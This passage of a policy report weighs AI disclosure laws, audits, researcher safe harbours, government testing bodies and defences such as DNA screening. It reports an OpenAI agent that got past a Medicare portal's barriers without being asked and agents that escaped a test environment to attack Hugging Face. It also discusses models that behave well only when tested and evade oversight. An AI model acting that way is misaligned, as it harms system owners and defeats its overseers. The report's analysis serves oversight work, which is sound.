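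Now suppose that company reports would reveal before the vote whether the danger is real. Both legislators would then adopt the rule only if it is, in which case the rule yields 30. The first legislator's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the second's rises from 10 to 0.5 × 30 = 15. The reports are therefore worth 6 units to the first and 5 to the second, even though the two legislators disagree about the rule.

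The reports would be worth nothing to somebody who is already certain, or under a government that would do the same thing whatever they contained. They are worth less if they arrive late. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for more evidence can serve to delay regulation. The example partly supports them. If half of the harm would happen before the reports came in, waiting would give the second legislator only 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, half of what he expects from adopting the rule at once. The first legislator would still do better to wait. So a disclosure law gives legislators no reason to postpone another measure that they already have good grounds to adopt.

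### Four duties

The table sets out the duties that legislators and researchers propose most often, with the scenario in which each is likely to achieve least.

| Duty | Who does what | By when | Who reads the result | Weakest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A large developer publishes and follows a plan for catastrophic risks | Review every year | Anyone | Concentration of power, which the plan need not cover |
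| Incident report | A developer reports critical safety incidents | 72 hours or 15 days, depending on the state | State officials | Ordinary technology, where much of the harm is gradual |
| Outside audit | A large developer hires an independent auditor | Every year | Officials and the public, with redactions | Loss of control, if a system can hide its behaviour |
| Safe harbour | A developer refrains from banning or suing researchers who test its models | No deadline | Whoever the researcher informs | Misuse, if attackers can pose as researchers |

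California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose some of these duties. All three laws use the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are 10^26 computing operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer.

### Published frameworks

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, the company must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.

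Critics object that these measures can produce paperwork without improving safety. The act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but does not set a standard. An official California Assembly analysis of an earlier version acknowledged that the bill did not prescribe one. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it fully.

The paperwork still has some force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. It is also illegal for a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Once several plans are public, officials can also see which company has committed to the least. But the penalties are weak. The maximum of $1 million per violation is only 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large,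 and the civil penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they also have duties under the act.

Publication reveals little about concentration of power, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits it and developers need not address it in their frameworks. The frameworks do little about ordinary harms either, but the transparency report must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which might help a hospital or employer choose a product.

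People who fear loss of control object that developers don't have to publish a report until they release a model, when a dangerous system could do its damage before then. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of risk from internal use, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule". In Illinois, the developer needs the state emergency agency's agreement to use a different schedule, which is an easy improvement.

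On balance, published frameworks are a robust measure. The main developers already published them before the law required it, so the law places little burden on large developers, but it also adds less than it seems to.

### Incident reports in three states and the EU

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

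| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
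| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes New York's 72 hours as starting when the company determines that an incident occurred, and a company can put off that determination by continuing to investigate. The Illinois wording makes such delay harder, because a court can examine what facts the company had and when it had them.

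New York makes up for this with a stronger regulator. Its new office will register developers, charge them fees and issue regulations, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so enforcement depends on how willing each state's attorney general is to sue.

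Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the act does not set a number of days. It defines a serious incident more broadly than the American laws do, to include serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by an AI system could therefore qualify, which makes the European duty more useful than the American ones if AI causes mainly ordinary harms.

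The common objection that such laws burden small firms is weak for these three, because few small firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. One that did would have to report incidents and publish a short description of the model, with its release date, languages and intended uses. A bigger drawback of the thresholds is that they exempt the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 from these duties, since it falls below the EU's threshold and even further below the American one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

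Duplication is a more reasonable complaint. A developer that operates nationally may have to report one event to three states in three forms. All three laws let state officials prevent this by accepting a federal reporting rule as a substitute. In California, the federal rule must be at least roughly as strict, and a company that opts for it and then breaks it also breaks the state law.

### The Medicare portal

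A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how these deadlines might work in practice. An OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures from Australia's national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got past the barriers and retrieved public and non-public files, though nobody had asked it to break in. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

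Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the most detailed chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. The agent got in before dawn on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but the documents support June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

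Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken far too long. Yet SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force, almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report the breach to anybody. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, results in harm;
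3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion of damage that would make it catastrophic. As far as the published accounts show, the agent overcame an Australian agency's barriers but did not deceive OpenAI. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's four categories, so the breach would be classified the same way there. The same is probably true in New York, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state's law shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. The breach also does not look like a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, because it harmed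 no one's health and disrupted no critical service.

These dates assume that every law had been in force and had covered the breach, and that the clock started on 12 August. They are the latest possible dates, because OpenAI may have known earlier.

| Rule | Report due | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
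| What happened | 10 September | 83 |

The stricter rule would have brought the news forward by 26 days and California's rule by 14, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A reporting deadline has no effect until a company notices what its systems have done, so a duty to monitor those systems, or at least to keep logs and review them regularly, might have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline.

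The report would also have gone to Californian officials, not to the victim. SB 53 lets those officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not require them or the developer to warn the victim. The form requires only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's belated email contained more than that, because it explained the weakness in the portal and offered a briefing.

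A law can make companies report incidents sooner without making the government respond faster. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it lay unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. According to KBIA, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing three days later.

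Legislators could close the gap in coverage by requiring developers to report any case in which their systems enter someone else's computers without permission, and to tell the owner of those computers first. Such reports would matter most if developers lost control of their systems, because a harmless breach may be the only warning before a harmful one. Under the American definitions, an incident mostly has to involve a death or injury before it must be reported.

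A wider definition would produce more false alarms. Albanese named three other Australian websites that OpenAI's agents might have touched, but Marles said those visits appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If the law had required developers to report every suspicion, officials could have received three false alarms along with the one real breach. Requiring evidence of unauthorised access would exclude most false alarms.

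OpenAI has already gone further than the statutes. In September it announced that it would track and disclose cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. A summary in Information Age's documents gives the timetable as six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and can drop the policy at any time. A law could adopt OpenAI's own categories, which would make it awkward for the company to call them unworkable.

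The July attack on Hugging Face is a closer case under SB 53. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment, so the fourth category might apply. That would depend on whether the agents used deception to get past OpenAI's controls, whether the test was meant to provoke such behaviour, and whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue each point at length, which is a problem when a developer has only 15 days to report.

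### Disclosures that help attackers

A report about a security flaw can teach criminals how to exploit it. The Medicare case suggests telling the owner privately first, letting the owner repair the system, and then publishing without the technical details. Services Australia wanted this too, and its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. But an agency can use such a veto to hide its own negligence, so publication should have a deadline that neither side can extend alone.

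The state laws limit public access to this information. Incident reports in California and Illinois are exempt from public records laws, and developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027.

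These precautions keep the danger small if the main worry is misuse. They work less well against concentration of power, because the officials who receive the reports learn things that journalists and opposition politicians cannot. California's confidential reports can at least go to the legislature as well as the governor.

### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking whether the developer has met its obligations and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor does not have to judge whether any model is safe, so an honest audit can confirm that a company follows its framework even if the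 framework is weak.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either of them to hold a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules remove the crudest incentives for leniency, but a strict auditor may still not get next year's contract, which is the main incentive. A legislature could address this by having a public office assign auditors and collect the fee from the developer. If power became concentrated, that office would need oversight, since it could send hostile auditors to companies the government dislikes.

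Auditors in Illinois can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the company may require them to read on its premises and limit their notes. They must describe their methods, list any conflicts of interest and report material departures from the rules. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy, so the company can withhold from them anything it can justify redacting. Giving one official the right to read the full report in a secure room would cost almost nothing.

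A yearly audit suits problems that develop slowly. It would probably have missed the Medicare breach, which took about an hour and which OpenAI itself overlooked for weeks. It may also fail to catch a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the auditor would see only the good behaviour and approve the system.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like that of its staff, could do better on both counts. They can follow internal models from week to week. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit them. There are no results yet by which to judge the arrangement, and it lacks the protection a statute could give. A company can end the access after an unwelcome finding, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with the non-profit METR shows that staff may not know what they are allowed to tell an evaluator.

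Audits are therefore a robust measure, but not quite a no-regret one. They help most when a company is misleading people about its precautions, whichever danger those precautions address. If AI is an ordinary technology, the audit fees bring little benefit, because the audits cover only catastrophic risks. Illinois could make the audits more useful by having auditors also test a sample of the company's claims about its models. The companies seem to find the current duty tolerable. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They also took part in negotiating its contents, so their support may mean that the burden is light or that they helped to make it light.

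### Safe harbours for researchers

Outside researchers look for faults by trying to make a model misbehave, which can break the developer's terms of use. A legal safe harbour would protect them if they followed rules such as telling the company about a dangerous flaw before anyone else and taking only the data needed to prove it. SB 53 does not include this protection.

Like a whistleblower law, a safe harbour suits any risk, because researchers can look for whatever worries them, from biased hiring advice to help with weapons. It would also help outside researchers check companies' own reports, as some did when they questioned OpenAI's August account of its agents' activity on Hugging Face.

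This protection has limited reach. Outsiders can test only the products they can use, so they could not have tested the Medicare agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model. They hardly need the protection for open models, since they can run the weights on their own machines.

The serious risk of the safe harbour is misuse. A developer can't easily tell whether someone probing a model for help with biological weapons is a researcher or an attacker, and a company that fears a lawsuit might be slow to cut off an attacker. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring researchers to register before they test the most dangerous abilities, and by letting the company suspend an account immediately as long as it reviews the decision within a few days. Registration might exclude amateurs, who sometimes find what professionals miss. For ordinary products, where a faulty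 answer might embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, registration is unnecessary and the safe harbour is close to a no-regret measure.

### The federal bill and state law

Congress may replace or reinforce all of this. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to have a licensed "independent verification organization" audit them every six months and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

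Licensing improves on Illinois's approach because a federal agency could refuse or withdraw a lenient auditor's licence. The proposed penalties were also much heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that ignored one duty for a month could owe $30 million.

In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. Such pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, failed in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that trade groups supported the new draft, while organisations including the labour federation AFL-CIO and the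 consumer group Public Citizen attacked its treatment of state law. The duties themselves were less contested. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

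On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. New York and Illinois could then keep their 72-hour deadlines even if the federal deadline stayed at 15 days. She would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. This power would answer the complaint about paperwork, but it goes beyond a duty to provide information, and a government could abuse it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text.

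The tech industry argues for one national rule on the grounds that conflicting state laws are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Its head, Matt Schruers, says differing rules burden smaller businesses most. That may be true of laws about online services, but the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers of models above 10^26 operations.

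A federal floor is more likely to hold up across the scenarios. If danger grows quickly, states can respond without waiting for Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as saying of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If a federal administration protects a favoured company, a state attorney general can still enforce the state's law. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the extra paperwork falls on a few very large firms. However, it is hard to decide which law is more protective. A state might require reports within 72 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule allowed 15 days and covered every break-in. Congress could avoid that dispute by applying the stricter rule to each element separately, so that a company would have to report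 every break-in within 15 days and every death within 72 hours.

Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The incoming Democratic majority may see less reason to trade away state laws.

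## Government expertise and defences against harm from any source

Incident reports and audits achieve little if nobody in government can understand them. After an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, ministers had to wait for the company to explain what the agent had done. Officials with the right training could at least have checked the explanation.

Technical expertise and many defences are useful whatever caused an incident. A company that refuses to make DNA for a dangerous virus hinders the attacker whether the design came from an AI system or a textbook. Such measures don't seem to depend on any forecast about AI, so they are among the best candidates for no-regret policies.

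### Testing bodies in Britain and the United States

The UK set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test the most powerful models, before release if possible. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from leading companies, universities and non-profits. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly £1 for each UK resident. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

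The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report from November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its whole budget would hire about 18 engineers at the median pay that Anthropic's engineers report, roughly $557,000, with no money left for computers.

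In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss how to prepare for advanced AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the panellists thought the government lacked the capacity to respond well. There was strong agreement on "no-regrets" actions, which the report describes as steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions. The options it drew from the meeting include government testing, crisis planning and a trusted way to exchange information with developers. But this description leaves out costs, so it is weaker than what "no-regret" means in this context.

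MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget tests may underestimate a model's hacking ability. One reason is that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, a tester who pays for 10 attempts has a 40 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed, while an attacker who pays for 100 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. One attempt at AISI's long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, the tester would spend $850 and the attacker $8,500, which many criminals could afford.

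AISI also has limited access to models. It can test open models without permission, but it needs a developer's cooperation to see an unreleased one. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Companies can decline this offer, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to decline.

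### Capture and abuse

Much of the government's AI expertise comes from the companies whose models it tests. AISI's chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People with this background understand the models, but they may share the industry's assumptions or hope to work there again.

Gifts also create ties between government and AI companies. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade association techUK, reports that the UK's new £165 million biosecurity initiative will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution could exceed the government's, at least at the companies' own prices.

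A government without expertise is even easier to capture, though, because officials who cannot test a model have to accept the developer's account of it. But a captured testing body carries a risk that an ignorant ministry does not, because it can reassure the public about a model that nobody has examined properly. Legislators can reduce this risk if they bar testers from owning shares in the companies they test, make them wait before returning to the industry, and require them to publish enough about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Paying for model access would also help, though it would leave less money for staff.

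A government might also abuse the expertise. A test that shows which model is best at hacking would help officials who want to spy on their critics. One option from the Federation of American Scientists is a single hub for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would bring together intelligence, planning and policy. The hub could speed up emergency responses, but it would put a lot of sensitive information in one place.

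The best safeguard against misuse of government expertise is to place it in a body that can test models and publish results but cannot license companies or block releases. Such a body adds little to what a bad government could learn from its intelligence agencies. With that limit and regular reports to the legislature, building government expertise is close to a no-regret policy. Even if AI is an ordinary technology, officials will buy it for hospitals and tax offices and will need to know whether it works.

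### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies, which build them to the requested sequence. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for wanting the DNA.

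Many of the largest suppliers screen voluntarily, and some follow a common protocol through an industry consortium. The US government tried to extend screening in 2024 with a framework that tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Such a rule covers universities but not private buyers who spend their own money.

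Screening DNA orders gives less protection than it seems to if only some suppliers do it. If nine in ten screen their orders, a careless buyer will probably be checked, but a determined one will look for the supplier that doesn't screen. An attacker can also split a sequence among several companies so that none sees the whole, or buy a benchtop machine and make the DNA privately. A law covering every supplier and every machine sold in the country could deal with much of this, though foreign suppliers would remain a problem.

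AI creates a newer gap in screening. The software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI design tools can propose proteins that might work like a known toxin but have a quite different sequence. Suppliers can update the software to predict what a sequence does, but its predictions about untested designs will always be guesses.

Screening also does little to prevent accidents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants faced scenarios including a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A laboratory with a good reason to order the DNA would have passed the customer check. Early detection is the natural second line of defence, and the UK is spending £100 million of its biosecurity funding on a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

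The burden of screening is modest. Suppliers pay for the software and for staff to review matches, and some researchers wait longer for harmless orders. Screening makes an attack harder for anyone who needs physical DNA, including a terrorist who has never used AI. Even an AI system acting on its own would have to get the material from somewhere. Screening therefore passes the test that loft insulation passed in climate policy.

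### Repairing software faster

Software repair is also useful whichever risk materialises, since criminals exploited flaws long before AI could find them. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, deliver it and get every user to install it, because an attacker can still exploit the flaw on any computer without the fix.

In October 2026 AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The Straits Times reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October to protect themselves. The shutdowns prevented some break-ins but left them without the websites.

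The UK's October budget included £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre. According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, the centre will use AI to search for critical flaws in infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will start a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence.

Finding flaws faster helps less if users install the fixes slowly. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to install a published fix, and attackers need two days to turn that fix into an attack. Each fix then leaves the hospital exposed for 28 days. If AI doubles the number of flaws defenders find and fix, the hospital has twice as many such periods unless it installs updates faster. Fixing the flaws is still right, because attackers might have found them first. But spending on automatic updates, spare equipment and replacing obsolete systems could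 easily protect a hospital more than spending on finding further flaws.

Some attacks do not depend on software flaws. In Professional Security's *Budget comments*, James Mackay of the security company MetaCompliance says that many attacks start with human error and that AI is making those aimed at people harder to spot. His company sells staff training, so he has an interest in making this claim, but fraudulent emails are a familiar example of such attacks.

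A government centre that finds software flaws could keep some secret for the government's spies to use. The law should therefore require it to tell the software's maker within a fixed time, with any exception subject to outside review. With that duty in place, faster repair is probably the clearest no-regret measure. It reduces crime if AI is an ordinary technology, makes misuse harder, and leaves fewer openings for a government or an AI system trying to break in.

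### Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as anyone can after an open release, but the developer may not know about the theft. The stolen model loses much of its value to ordinary criminals once an open model catches up, which takes four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. A hostile state could use the stolen model immediately and study it to improve its own models.

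California's SB 53 sets no standard for how developers secure their weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in seven American security regimes, which cover chemical plants, nuclear power stations, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified information held by contractors, and other sensitive defence information. They also interviewed people from government, the AI industry and computer security.

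They found that a regime needs a body with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards that make companies comply. The regimes had trouble when any of these was weak.

- Authority: the electricity industry's voluntary standards failed to bind some companies until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The chemical programme lost its legal authority in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce it.
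- Requirements: the chemical programme's guidance on computer security went more than a decade without an update.
- Checking: the number of investigators for health records fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, while complaints rose substantially. Some of the scanning tools for payment-card security missed known flaws, so insecure businesses received certificates.

A slow check can backfire. A federal scheme for approving cloud services took so long that some agencies used services it had not approved.

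Mitch and colleagues then compared four options for AI. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
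| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

They write that strict government standards may be justified if officials believe frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if officials take a more measured view. The choice therefore depends on a forecast, which a no-regret measure is supposed to avoid.

Strict standards would help most against theft by a hostile state. They might also help against loss of control, because limits on what can leave a company's servers could stop a system from copying itself elsewhere. But Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that such standards could favour rich companies and shut out small ones. That would be a serious drawback if the danger is concentration of power. If AI is an ordinary technology, much of the expense would be unnecessary.

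Basic precautions are easier to justify. A developer could limit how many employees can copy the weights, log every copy and pay outsiders to try to break in. These steps would probably be worth their cost in any scenario, since the weights are among the company's most valuable assets. Companies may still do too little, because a theft can harm the public far more than it harms the developer, and because each company fears falling behind while it improves its security. The IPCC said that a no-regrets option requires this kind of market failure.

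The evidence does not show how strict the rules should be. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produced the best security because the companies involved publish so little about how well they perform. The researchers also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

### Rehearsing an emergency

Some attacks will get past these defences, and officials may then have only hours to make decisions they have never discussed. RAND's exercises on AI emergencies give an idea of what those decisions would be.

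*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

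Players found it hard to respond without knowing whether China or a rogue AI system was responsible, because the responses they favoured in each case were hard to combine. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

They therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, and called these "no-regret". Examples were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The term again doesn't reflect the downsides. Isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised could cut off a hospital or bank that relies on it.

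The players also identified several things they would have needed:

- a quick way to analyse an AI model and trace its owner;
- a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first;
- a means of shutting down particular systems without shutting down everything;
- secure communications and backups for critical services;
- estimates of what emergency measures would do to the economy;
- a plan that somebody had written beforehand.

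Some of these gaps appear in very different crises. Girven describes a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence and an American company claims to have already built it. Over six runs, players in this scenario also needed rapid analysis of AI threats and a better way to work with AI companies. European governments have begun similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

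The players' requests are weak evidence that the remedies would work, because people facing a cyberattack will naturally ask for better cyber analysis. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, so the requests came largely from people who study such crises professionally.

One reason to agree on actions in advance is speed. If the damage doubles every day, a government that acts two days sooner faces a quarter of the damage. Advance agreement can also restrain a government, because a plan can set out who may order a shutdown, how long it may last and who reviews it. Officials improvising in a panic are more likely to take whatever powers they can.

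Writing and rehearsing a plan takes little more than officials' time, so it is close to a no-regret measure, but building the equipment may not be. In two of the runs, players who considered putting shutdown switches into many connected products raised concerns about security and civil rights. A hacker might trigger the switches, or a government might use them against its opponents.

### The Rideout proposal

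RAND's "Rideout" strategy applies similar thinking to rivalry between states. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race, in which each country believes that whoever builds artificial general intelligence first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That belief gives a country a reason to cut corners, and perhaps to attack a rival that is about to win.

Their answer draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces able to survive a first strike stabilised the rivalry by reducing the temptation to launch one. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If it could withstand a rival's temporary lead, losing the race would matter less. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow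 it down.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic argument for the same preference. He expects accidents to become a normal cost of using AI, so a country's success will depend on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents. With invented numbers, a country that gains 100 units and loses 40 ends up with 60, while a slower country that gains 80 and loses 10 ends up with 70. Jackson thinks resilience matters more as the risks grow, while in milder futures it may mainly protect profit margins.

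Both arguments support spending on backups and recovery. Rideout's military half is harder to defend as a no-regret policy. China might see new American counter-weapons as preparation for an attack, which could intensify the race, and a government seeking power at home could use some of them against its own citizens. The strategy also doesn't try to change the pace of AI development, which makes it acceptable to people who value progress but offers little to those who think the danger comes from the next system, whichever country builds it.

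### If the system is too capable for the defences

Defences may do very little against a highly capable AI system that nobody controls. Many players in the Robot Insurgency exercises thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Jackson's case for resilience doesn't cover this danger, because his scenarios lie between abundance and cataclysm.

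However, the first systems to escape control might be stoppable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and the one in the Medicare portal got past the barriers of a public website. Better security could have stopped or slowed both. Suppose a system has to get through five defences and each has a 20 per cent chance of stopping it. It gets through all five only 33 per cent of the time. This assumes that the defences fail independently, which is reasonable for a system of moderate ability but not for one clever enough to defeat them all in the same way.

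Even if defences were useless against the most capable AI systems, DNA screening and software repair would keep most of their value, because a country threatened by such a system would still face criminals and its hospitals would still run flawed software. These measures could therefore improve on present practice in that scenario too, although the improvement would be trivial compared with the danger.

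Defences that rely on AI agents are less certain to be harmless. The UK's Cyber Shield would place such agents close to the systems it protects, and Mackay notes that nobody yet knows how far they will act without human oversight. An agent that can repair a power company's software can also damage it. Governments can keep most of the benefit by letting AI find flaws and draft fixes while people approve each change to a critical system. This would slow repairs, but it would avoid giving an unreliable system the access an attacker would want.

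## Combining the measures and knowing when they are not enough

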